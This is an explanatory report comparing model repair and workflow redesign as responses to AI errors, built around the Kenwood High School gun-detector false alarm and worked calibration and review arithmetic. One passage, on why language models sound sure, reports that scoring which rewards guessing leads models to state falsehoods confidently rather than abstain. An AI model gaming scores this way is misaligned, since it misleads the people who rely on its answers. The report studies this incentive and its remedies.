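# Improving the model or redesigning the workflow as responses to AI errors in high-stakes work

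## Two ways to respond to an AI tool's errors

Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and engineering firms use AI tools to read scans, check documents, flag suspect payments and find faults, and all of these tools are sometimes wrong. An organisation can respond to these errors in two broad ways. It can change the model, for instance by training it on more data, correcting the confidence it attaches to its outputs, or letting it decline hard cases. It can also change the work around the model, such as who checks an output, when, with what information, and what record they leave. People who study and use these tools disagree about which helps more, and some would rather remove the human reviewer or the tool itself.

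Both repairs were available to Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland after its gun detector raised a false alarm in October 2025. Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes the detector, which the district introduced in 2023. It searches images from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), alerts that reach a set score go first to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who pass some of them on to the schools. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the district's safety office then either validates the alert and calls the police or cancels it, which ends the matter. Principals get the same notifications, but only for awareness.

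On 20 October the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two district safety officials and a police liaison had looked at the images and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. Allen told WMAR, in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him.

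Omnilert could improve the model by retraining it on pictures of hands holding harmless things, since Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had set off the alert. It could also raise the score at which the software sends an alert, but the software would then miss more real guns. The district could improve the workflow by changing what happens after a cancellation. Fifteen people had received the alert, and anyone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reported. The inspector general mostly recommended workflow changes, including that the district review how many people get alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that training take place twice a year. Four students who sued in November 2026 want similar changes. They ask the court to bar the tool until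 the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, the case page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. Omnilert's spokesperson told CBS News in *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* that the system "operated as designed" because it had sent a possible threat to people for review.

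The timeline favours repairing the workflow in this instance, because the reviewers caught the model's error within two minutes and the harm came from a gap in the steps after their review. Still, each false alert is another chance for the process to fail, and a better model would have produced fewer. Some failures can't be fixed by retraining the model or adding a second reviewer. In January 2025 a student with a pistol killed a classmate at a Nashville school that used the same product. Omnilert confirmed to Undark that the gun never came into view of a camera running the software (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026).

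### Terms

Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are right. A tool that is right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases has an accuracy of 95%. Accuracy is nearly useless for rare events, because a gun detector that never sent an alert would be right about almost every image from a school camera. Discrimination is how well a model's scores separate cases with different outcomes, regardless of their absolute values. It is perfect if every image with a gun scores higher than every image without one, even if all the scores lie between 0.01 and 0.02. A threshold is the score that triggers an action, such as sending an alert.

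Figures in public debate often measure none of these. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached Baltimore County schools over two years required the police, and the students' complaint infers from this a false-positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that this does not follow, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. That rate also leaves out the 96% of flagged objects that Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out, and any guns that the software missed.

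A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the outputs it gives 90% confidence are correct. The complaint alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at Kenwood at 90%. If it did, that one false alarm is not evidence against its calibration, because one in ten such alerts should be false. Testing its calibration would require comparing its stated confidence with the outcomes of many alerts.

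*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration more generally. A rule Φ sorts cases into groups, and a model is calibrated for that grouping if its confidence in an answer equals the frequency with which that answer is true in the group. In symbols, f_y(x) = P(y | Φ(x)), where x is the case and y the answer. The choice of groups matters a great deal, because if all cases are in a single group, a model can be calibrated by reporting the same confidence for every case. A tool that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence on each output is perfectly calibrated in this weak sense, but its confidence does not help anyone find the errors.

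A workflow is the sequence of steps, people, checks and records through which an AI output becomes a decision. At Kenwood, an alert should have gone from the camera to Omnilert's staff, then to the safety office, and only then to the police. Deployment design is the deliberate choice of that workflow, including which tasks the tool may be used for and, for a gun detector, which cameras run it. The developer, here Omnilert, builds the model, and the deployer, here the school district, uses it in its work. Omnilert also staffs the first check. A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve an output before it takes effect. The safety office officially had that role, but the principal's call bypassed it.

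An audit trail records the inputs, the model version, the output, what the reviewer saw and did, and the result, so that a past decision can be reconstructed. Time stamps on the alert and its cancellation let investigators reconstruct the evening at Kenwood almost minute by minute. They also heard that principals had received in-person training before the launch, but could not verify this because nobody supplied attendance logs.

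Problems outside the model are common. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) identifies eleven kinds, based on fieldwork in an English fall-prevention programme, 22 studies of tools in use, and workshops with practitioners. In one of those studies, clinicians rarely saw the medical histories a tool had generated because overworked nurses had no capacity to print and deliver them, a problem that greater accuracy would not have solved. Other problems could be fixed by changing either the system or the workflow. For example, one hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test while introducing a system that warns of deteriorating patients, and the inputs no longer matched the scale the model was built to use. Engineers could rescale the input, or the hospital could require the laboratory to announce such changes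 in advance.

### What recalibration changes

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores after training so that they match observed frequencies. Many methods use an increasing function, so a higher old score always becomes a higher new one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) contains a short proof that, except in ties, the option with the highest score before this adjustment still has the highest score afterwards. The model therefore gives the same answers, including the wrong ones.

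Recalibration changes the confidence a model reports but leaves its answers the same. Suppose a model reports 97% confidence on each of 400 benefit claims and is right about 320 of them, or 80%. The office sends any claim with confidence below 90% to a caseworker. Before recalibration, none of these claims reaches a caseworker. Afterwards, the model reports 80% confidence on each, and all 400 do. Claimants benefit only if caseworkers correct some of the 80 wrong answers, which won't happen if the low confidence score appears on a screen that nobody opens.

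Recalibrating confidence with a rising function also doesn't help if the office reviews a fixed number of claims, such as the 400 least certain each week, because the order of the claims stays the same. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains this and adds that temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, can bring small improvements because dividing all of a model's raw scores by one constant can reorder cases. A much better order requires a scoring method trained to tell easy cases from hard ones. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) notes that even after good calibration, predictions with the same confidence can carry different risks of error.

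Changing the scale of a tool's scores can also make a signal of doubt less reliable. LIRICAL, a program that ranks candidate rare diseases for a patient, reports its scores as both likelihood ratios and probabilities, with the same diagnoses in the same order. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) compares two signals of doubt, the top score alone and the gap between the top two. The gap was slightly better with likelihood ratios, by 0.056 on the paper's measure, but much worse with probabilities, by 0.281. The likelihood ratios run past 10^29, so the top probability is at its maximum in 79.8% of cases, and the gap between the top two probabilities is zero in 28%.

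### Assistance, combination and delegation

How useful such a mark is depends on how the person and the model share the work. Nalisnick and colleagues describe three basic arrangements. By far the most popular is assistance, in which the person decides with the model's advice, as when a radiologist consults image-reading software. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a legal example, a test with people who review requests for default judgments, which a plaintiff can win when the defendant never responds. With an AI assistant, the reviewers were 24% to 34% faster and more accurate on both major and minor categories of error.

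Combination uses a rule to merge the model's judgement with the person's. Astronomers have identified supernovae this way, from volunteers' votes and a neural network's output. One such rule multiplies the model's probability for each possible answer by how often the person gives the response they gave when that answer is true. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a growth is malignant, and the doctor calls it benign. If this doctor says "benign" for 90% of benign growths and 20% of malignant ones, the products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for malignant and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for benign. Dividing 0.14 by their sum, 0.41, gives a merged chance of malignancy of about 34%. The rule assumes that, given the truth, the doctor's answer is independent of the model's. That assumption probably fails if the doctor has already seen the model's answer.

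Delegation sends each case to either the model or a person. For example, online platforms let a model remove obviously prohibited content and send ambiguous posts to a person. Abstention, in which the model declines to answer and a person usually decides instead, is a form of delegation. In theory, the best policy is to send a case to the person whenever they are more likely to be right than the model's top answer is. This requires estimating both probabilities, and Nalisnick and colleagues show that the estimate cannot be fully accurate when the person relies on information the system never observes, such as what a doctor has learned about a patient over a long acquaintance.

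All three arrangements aim at complementarity, in which person and model together do better than either alone. A better model does not guarantee this. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study by Bansal and others in which improving the model lowered the team's performance.

### A running example

In a hypothetical example, an AI tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 500 errors. Human reviewers check every output. They correct 60% of the tool's wrong outputs (their catch rate), which leaves 200 errors. They also change 1% of its 9,500 correct outputs to wrong ones (their wrong-override rate), which adds 95 errors.

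| Model's output | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (9,500) | 9,405 | 95 |
| Wrong (500) | 300 | 200 |
| Total (10,000) | 9,705 | 295 |

In general,

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

where e is the model's error rate, c the catch rate and w the wrong-override rate. Here that is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295, or 2.95%. Almost a third of the final errors are the reviewers' own, although they spoil only one correct output in a hundred.

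A model repair lowers e, while a workflow repair raises c or lowers w. If e falls by half and the reviewers work as before, about 198 errors remain. If c rises to 80% with the original model, 195 remain. But reviewers may read a more accurate tool's outputs less carefully, which would leave more than 198 errors in the first case. Using a single value for c also simplifies how review works. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which adds the cost of review and the loss from an error to similar arithmetic, warns of uneven reviewer skill, correlated errors and delays in the queue.

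*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates American food-assistance payments, with AI flagging likely payment errors and people correcting them. The AI's detection rate and the reviewers' success rate both start at 80%. When either rate fell to 60% and the other stayed at 80%, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When unflagged cases also received ordinary review, 25 jurisdictions met the target with lower detection and 24 with lower reviewer success. The results are similar largely because the simulation removes an error only if the AI flags it and a person then fixes it. The simulation also includes types of error that the AI cannot detect, which remain even if it detects all the others.

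The formula has to be extended when reviewers see only the outputs marked as doubtful. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among the unreviewed outputs as e(1 − R)/(1 − b), where b is the share of outputs sent to review and R is the share of all errors found in those outputs. Suppose the hypothetical tool marks 2,000 outputs that contain 300 of its 500 errors. The other 8,000 then contain 200 errors, a rate of 2.5%. Reviewers with the same rates as before miss 120 of the 300 errors and introduce errors into 17 correct outputs, which leaves 337 errors in total. This is somewhat worse than full review, but reviewers read only a fifth as many outputs. If the tool marked outputs at random, the total would be 459.

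### Where the positions part

Some people favor improving the model, arguing that if an error is prevented, nobody has to catch it. Others favor redesigning the workflow, arguing that some errors will always remain and that the harm depends on what people can see and do when one occurs. A third group would remove the human reviewer, because people miss errors, add their own and make a decision look safer than it is. A fourth would stop using the tool for tasks where no affordable repair makes its errors tolerable.

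Much of this disagreement is about facts. The catch rate in real work may be far from 60%, particularly if reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. It is also uncertain whether people decide better when a model's confidence is better calibrated, and whether gains from experiments hold up in live use. Much of the best evidence on live use comes from health care and may not apply to a court or a benefits office. People also dispute whether audit trails prevent errors or only help to explain them afterwards. A deployer that buys its model often cannot retrain it, and the developer may have no say over who reads the alerts, so it matters who can make each repair and who is legally required to make it.

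## The case for improving the model

People who would improve the model first argue that reviewers don't have to catch errors the model never makes. In the running example, reviewers read all 10,000 outputs and reduce the error rate from 5% to 2.95%. A model with a 2.95% error rate would match that without any review, and its error rate wouldn't rise when reviewers are tired or the queue is long.

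A fix to the model is also easier to distribute than a change to the workflow. If Omnilert retrained its gun detector, every school that runs the software could have the new version. But each district has to make its own changes to how it handles cancelled alerts and train its own principals.

Models also improve quickly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 75% of the questions wrongly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%. Both came out in 2025, and a court or benefits office would struggle to reorganise its checks that fast. But the newer model made fewer errors because it declined to answer 52% of the questions, against 1% for o4-mini. It answered 22% correctly, slightly fewer than o4-mini's 24%, and when it did answer, it was still wrong more than half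 the time. In a hospital or a court, somebody would have to deal with the questions it declined, so the gain depends on whether the model declines the ones it would have got wrong.

### When to accept an output without review

Suppose an error costs 20, and a review costs 1 and always finds the right answer. If p is the probability that an output is right, accepting it unreviewed has an expected cost of 20(1 − p). Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

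20(1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 0.95.

In general, an organisation should accept an output if p > 1 − r/k, where p is the probability that the output is correct, r is the cost of a review and k is the cost of an error. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published a paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections in 1970.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a marking scheme. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). A penalty of 19 gives the same 95% threshold, because compared with a review, accepting a right output saves 1, and accepting a wrong one loses 20 but saves 1, for a net loss of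 19.

The rule fails if the model is overconfident. If 1,000 outputs are marked 97% but only 90% of them are right, they all skip review because 97% is above the threshold. The organisation expects errors to cost 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 per output, but they actually cost 0.10 × 20 = 2. It loses 2,000 on outputs it could have reviewed for 1,000. If they had been marked 90%, they would all have gone to a reviewer.

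That saving assumes perfect reviewers, but those in the running example correct 60% of wrong outputs and spoil 1% of correct ones. With them, a reviewed output from this batch costs 1.98 (1 for the review and 0.98 for the errors that remain), so recalibration saves only 20 over the whole batch. The threshold for accepting an output also drops, from 95% to about 90%. People who favour improving the model see this as a reason to prefer higher accuracy to more checking.

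### Measuring calibration

Engineers check a model's confidence by grouping its outputs and comparing the stated confidence in each group with the share that turned out to be right. Here is an invented set of 1,000 outputs:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 500 | 90% | 7 points too confident |
| 85% | 300 | 80% | 5 points too confident |
| 60% | 200 | 65% | 5 points too cautious |

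The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the calibration error depends on how engineers choose the groups. If they merge the lower two groups in the table, the merged group has an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 74%. The calibration error then falls from 6 points to 4, although no output has changed. A model can also bring the error to zero by reporting its overall accuracy, here 82%, as its confidence in every output.

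The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The outputs in the table score 0.1422. If each group's confidence matched the share of its outputs that were right, they would score 0.1385. A model that reported 82% every time would score 0.1476, the worst of the three, because its confidence would not separate likely errors from the rest. The Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and discrimination, and a poor score alone isn't enough to tell which one is the problem.

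### Correcting it

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the raw score z of each possible answer by one number, T, before the model converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 evens out the probabilities and so lowers the model's confidence in its top answer. Engineers choose the T that makes the true answers most probable overall in a set of cases the model did not train on.

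For a tool that answers yes or no, a T of about 1.58 lowers a confidence of 97% to 90%, which matches the accuracy of the top group in the table. The same T lowers 85% to 75% and 60% to 56%, which is too low because those groups are right 80% and 65% of the time. The fitted T would therefore be a compromise between the groups. Engineers can instead correct each group separately, but only if they have enough labelled cases in every group.

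Once the confidence of all three groups is correct, none of the 1,000 outputs has a confidence above 95%, so the organisation has to review them all. This is much better than wrongly trusting half of them, but it saves no work. To accept some outputs without review, the organisation needs a model that is right more often or one whose confidence better separates right outputs from wrong ones.

A curve of error against the share of cases answered shows how well a model's confidence separates its correct outputs from its wrong ones. Engineers sort the outputs by confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. In the table, the model is wrong on 10% of outputs if it answers only the most confident half, about 14% if it answers 80% of cases, and 18% if it answers everything. With a perfect ordering, it could answer 82% of cases without an error. Recalibration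 hardly changes this curve because it mostly keeps the outputs in the same order. An organisation therefore needs the curve to see what it can gain from abstention, and calibration to set the threshold correctly.

Learning to defer also estimates whether the person would do better than the model on a case. User studies that Nalisnick and colleagues cite suggest that people often don't decide better when they see a better-calibrated percentage.

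### Lists of possible answers

A model can also show uncertainty by giving several answers, and conformal prediction is a method for deciding how many. Suppose a hospital wants lists of diagnoses that include the right one for 90% of patients. It takes 999 past patients with known diagnoses who were not in the model's training data. For each, it records one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, and then it finds the 900th smallest of these numbers. If that is 0.92, a new patient's list includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 8%. If the model gives a patient 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 6% for a blood clot, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

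Part of the appeal is that the guarantee holds even for a bad model, which produces longer lists. The main condition is that new patients resemble past ones. But the guarantee holds on average across many patients, so it does not give this particular patient a 90% chance that the right diagnosis is on the list, and the model may tend to underrate blood clots in particular.

The 90% guarantee also doesn't apply to each subgroup. If a hospital has 900 adult patients and 100 children, and the lists contain the right diagnosis for 855 adults and 45 children, the overall rate is 90% even though the lists fail more than half of the children. The hospital could run the procedure separately for children if it has enough past cases, but it can do this only for groups it has thought of. Ordinary calibration has the same weakness, since it also depends on the choice of groups. A policy of accepting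 every list with a single diagnosis and sending longer ones to a doctor has the same problem, because the 90% applies to all lists together and the single-diagnosis lists may be wrong more often.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a conversation. The person proposes a list of answers, the model revises it, and they repeat this. The user sets two limits: how often the model may drop a right answer that the person had, and how often it may fail to add one that the person missed. The method adjusts its thresholds after every case, because the model's replies change what the person proposes next and thresholds fixed on past cases don't work. It kept to the limits in a simulated diagnostic task and in a study with online workers who solved picture problems. However, it needs the right answer after each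 case, which a benefits office may not learn for months, if at all.

### Why language models sound sure

All of this is easiest for a model that picks from a fixed set of answers. When a language model writes free text, it is less clear what counts as its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three candidates: the probability of the text, a percentage the model outputs when prompted for one, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing.

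A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer of 100 tokens at 99% each has a probability of about 37%, even if the only doubt was about wording. Engineers can adjust for length, but the probability of one answer is still split among its different wordings, such as "the appeal was late" and "the claimant missed the deadline". Some researchers therefore group responses by meaning first, though no standard method exists.

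Stated percentages avoid this problem, but they may partly reflect the wording of the request. The signals can also disagree within one model, and a deployer can't always choose between them. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of abstention, tested stated confidence on the older GPT-4o mini because GPT-5 mini does not reveal its token probabilities.

Free text is also harder to judge as right or wrong. A discharge summary might contain thirty statements, one of them false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts any response with a falsehood as an error, but acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural.

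"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It learns spelling well because the patterns recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In the paper's simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. This is because the number of facts seen only once indicates how many others the model has never seen.

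Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". The penalty L is then zero, so the threshold for answering is also zero, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose versions that guess.

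Later training also encourages confident answers. Much of it rewards responses that human raters like, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained for conversation are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes. Kalai and colleagues prove that the usual marking rewards guessing, but they don't measure how many of today's errors result from it.

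Their 2026 article includes an experiment on how marking affects the choice of a repair. They gave four models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, then added a check in which each model answered every question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the scores in the article.

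| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for the fourth. It also lowered every model's share of right answers, the usual measure, so a developer competing on a leaderboard would have reason to leave it out. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in each question, so that a model can take the penalty for a wrong answer into account. With the scheme stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

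Researchers disagree about how much such repairs can achieve. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and others that every language model will produce false output on some input, which would make disclosing and managing errors the realistic aims. OpenAI replies that false answers are avoidable because a model can abstain. These claims can both be true, as a system described by Kalai and colleagues shows. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never states a falsehood, but it leaves nearly all the work to somebody else. OpenAI sells models, and most of the 2025 paper's authors worked there, so the company and those authors have an interest in the view that better models can solve the problem.

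### How reliable current models are

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent measurement of models' stated confidence. It tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requiring a percentage confidence with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 that somebody would get by guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence.

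The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. Reporting 70.5% confidence on every question would have given the volunteer a score of 0.208, and reporting 82.7% on every question would have given Gemini 0.143, so the volunteer gained more than Gemini did by varying the percentages. The scores alone don't show whether the volunteer's percentages were better calibrated, better at separating doubtful answers from safe ones, or both.

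ffrench-Constant and colleagues also emphasise that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin, because the top two models tie to three decimal places and the Brier score partly measures accuracy anyway. Their finding about newer models matters more to the case for model repair. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, came last with 0.367, behind models from the previous generation. An update that reaches every user at once can therefore make confidence worse for all of them at once. The benchmark is small, one person wrote all the questions, and developers have since released newer models, so the rankings matter less than the spread.

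The four models in the SimpleQA experiment were also poor at abstaining when unsure. Kalai and colleagues told them how much credit they would get for abstaining, and they abstained more as the credit rose. When abstaining earns 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, answering is worthwhile only above 75% or 90% confidence, which is equivalent to an error penalty of 3 or 9. At both levels, all four models without the extra check would have scored higher by never answering. The 95% threshold in the earlier example corresponds to a penalty of 19. SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president, and a tool that reads benefit forms may be far more reliable. Still, models that could answer up to 71% of these questions could not be trusted to decide which ones to answer when errors were heavily penalized.

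Deployers can't easily look up how well calibrated a model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of the reports give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none includes calibration. OpenAI reported it for GPT-4 but stopped doing so in later releases. Most of these benchmarks already have clearly right or wrong answers, so to measure calibration a developer would only need to record the model's confidence as well.

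### When the cases change

Critics of model repair object that calibration holds only for the kind of cases on which it was measured. Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where half of the patients have a disease, and the model gives one patient a 90% chance of having the disease. The odds start at 1 to 1, and the evidence raises them to 9 to 1. At a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same evidence raises them only to 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. The model would still give 90%.

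The clinic can, however, recalibrate the model on its own patients. That would work well in this example because the disease looks the same in both places and the model still ranks patients in the right order. Recalibration works less well if the inputs have changed, as with the hospital blood test described earlier, because engineers then have to convert the input or retrain the model. Language models have a similar weakness with unusual questions. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may fail when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because that version of the riddle is rare in their training data.

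Critics also object that the worst errors are the confident ones, because they pass the threshold and nobody reviews them. Chow's rule lets some of these through deliberately. If outputs are in fact 96% likely to be right, finding each error would take an average of 25 reviews, and the rule is set here to treat one error as being as bad as 20 reviews. The real danger is that the confidence is too high. Asking a model twice catches some of these errors, but GPT-5 was still wrong on 14% of the SimpleQA questions after that check, mostly where it had given the same wrong answer twice.

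Retraining the model or giving it documents to consult can remove errors that come from missing knowledge, but not errors that come from the case itself, such as when a claimant has left out a date that decides the claim. For those, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that the model abstain.

An organisation can find out whether confident errors have become more common by checking a random sample of the outputs it would otherwise accept. If outputs marked 97% are right 97% of the time, a sample of 200 will contain about 6 errors. If they are right only 90% of the time, it will contain about 20, a difference too large to be chance. Smaller changes are harder to detect. A fall to 95% would raise the expected number to 10, which could easily be chance, and the organisation would need about 1,000 cases to be fairly sure. It would have to repeat the check whenever the developer updates the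 model or the mix of cases changes. It also needs people who can establish the right answer for every case in the sample.

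## The case for redesigning the workflow

Even good models make errors, and when a model abstains, someone has to find the answer. People who favour redesigning the workflow conclude that an organisation needs a plan for wrong and missing outputs whichever model it buys.

They add that harm depends on what happens after an output. A simple formula for the expected harm from a model's errors is

N × e × (1 − c) × (1 − v) × k

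where e and c are the error rate and catch rate as before, N is the number of cases, v the share of the remaining errors that somebody reverses before they do damage, and k the cost of an error. (It leaves out the errors that reviewers add.) In the running example, with a cost of 20 and no reversals, the harm is 4,000. If the office holds each decision for a week, and the people affected report half of the remaining errors in that time, the harm falls to 2,000, although neither the model nor the reviewers have improved. A model repair changes e, while a deployer can work on everything else in the formula.

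A deployer can also change its workflow right away. Baltimore County's schools can't retrain Omnilert's detector, but they could take principals off the alert list in an afternoon.

### Origins in safety engineering

Much of this thinking comes from the study of industrial plants and aircraft. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and somebody who rarely does a job by hand loses the skill to do it in an emergency. A better machine can make both problems worse. A reviewer sees 19 right outputs for every wrong one when a tool has an error rate of 5%, and 199 when the rate is 0.5%.

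The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If three checks each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% get past all three, but if they all miss the same errors, 20% get through. So a second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first.

Workplace safety specialists rank remedies in a hierarchy of controls. Removing the hazard comes first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then physical safeguards, then rules and training, and last protective equipment. For an AI tool, removal means not using it for a task, and replacement means a better model. Software that blocks the filing of a document with an unchecked citation is a safeguard, and a memo telling staff to check citations is a rule. The ranking only partly supports redesigning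 the workflow, since a better model comes above most changes in procedure. It also suggests that the twice-yearly training the inspector general recommended for Baltimore's schools will achieve less than changing who receives the alerts.

### The model as one part of a treatment

*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compares a medical model to a drug. A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients, and outside those limits it may have no effect or kill the patient. The drug and these conditions together form an "intervention ensemble", an idea that co-author Alex John London, a philosopher, had earlier helped develop for drug research. On this view, a hospital should judge an AI tool's whole ensemble, which has six elements: the purpose, the task and how the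 tool's output enters a decision, the performance required, performance in different groups of patients, the conditions and limits of use, and monitoring.

Their worked example is IDx-DR, which screens adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in ordinary clinics. In a trial at ten sites, it detected 87% of patients with the disease and cleared 90% of those without it. The trial tested the model together with a set way of using it. Staff had four hours of training, used a standard camera and positioned patients in a set way, and the tool could give only two recommendations, to see a specialist or to come back in 12 months. Reinmund and colleagues describe an evaluation of another retinopathy tool in which photographs were of lower quality when the room was not dark enough. A clinic that buys the software but doesn't darken the room is not using the system that the trial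 tested.

As with calibration, how often a positive result is right depends on the mix of patients. In the trial, where 24% of patients had the disease, 73% of positive results were right, but in a clinic where 5% of patients have it, only about 31% would be.

There is little evidence for the ensemble idea itself. McCradden and colleagues have not tested whether their framework improves anything. They found no published monitoring plan for IDx-DR and no study of whether it saves anyone's sight. They cite a review in which two fifths of AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care. This result fits their view that accuracy alone does not help patients, although some of those tools may have been inaccurate.

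### Patterns of workflow repair

The simplest change is to restrict the tool to fewer tasks. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 cases in the running example are handwritten forms, and the model makes 300 of its 500 errors on them. If staff handle those forms without the tool, the model's errors fall to 200. But staff then have 2,000 cases to do by hand, and they will make mistakes of their own. The office also has to recognise the excluded cases in advance and keep people from gradually starting to use the tool on them anyway.

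Another option is to have the reviewer judge first. A reviewer who has already seen the model's answer may look for reasons to agree with it, so the software hides the answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. This guards against automation bias and keeps the reviewer in practice, which was one of Bainbridge's concerns. But it saves no labour, because the reviewer does the whole task. Some reviewers will also enter any answer just to see the model's.

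Independent double reading goes further. The person and the model judge every case without seeing each other's answers, and an arbiter settles disagreements. European breast-screening programmes have long used two radiologists this way, and a Swedish trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. Suppose the question is yes or no, the model is wrong 5% of the time, the person and the arbiter are each wrong 10% of the time, and all their errors are independent. In 10,000 cases, the person and the model agree on a wrong answer 50 times. They disagree 1,400 times, and the arbiter gets 140 of those wrong. That makes 190 errors in total, compared with 295 in the running example.

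That gain depends on the person and the model making errors independently. If the person finds the same cases hard and gets 30% of the model's 500 errors wrong too, the two agree on 150 wrong answers. The arbiter adds about 120 errors, for a total of 270. The office would pay for 10,000 full readings and 1,200 arbitrations to prevent 25 errors.

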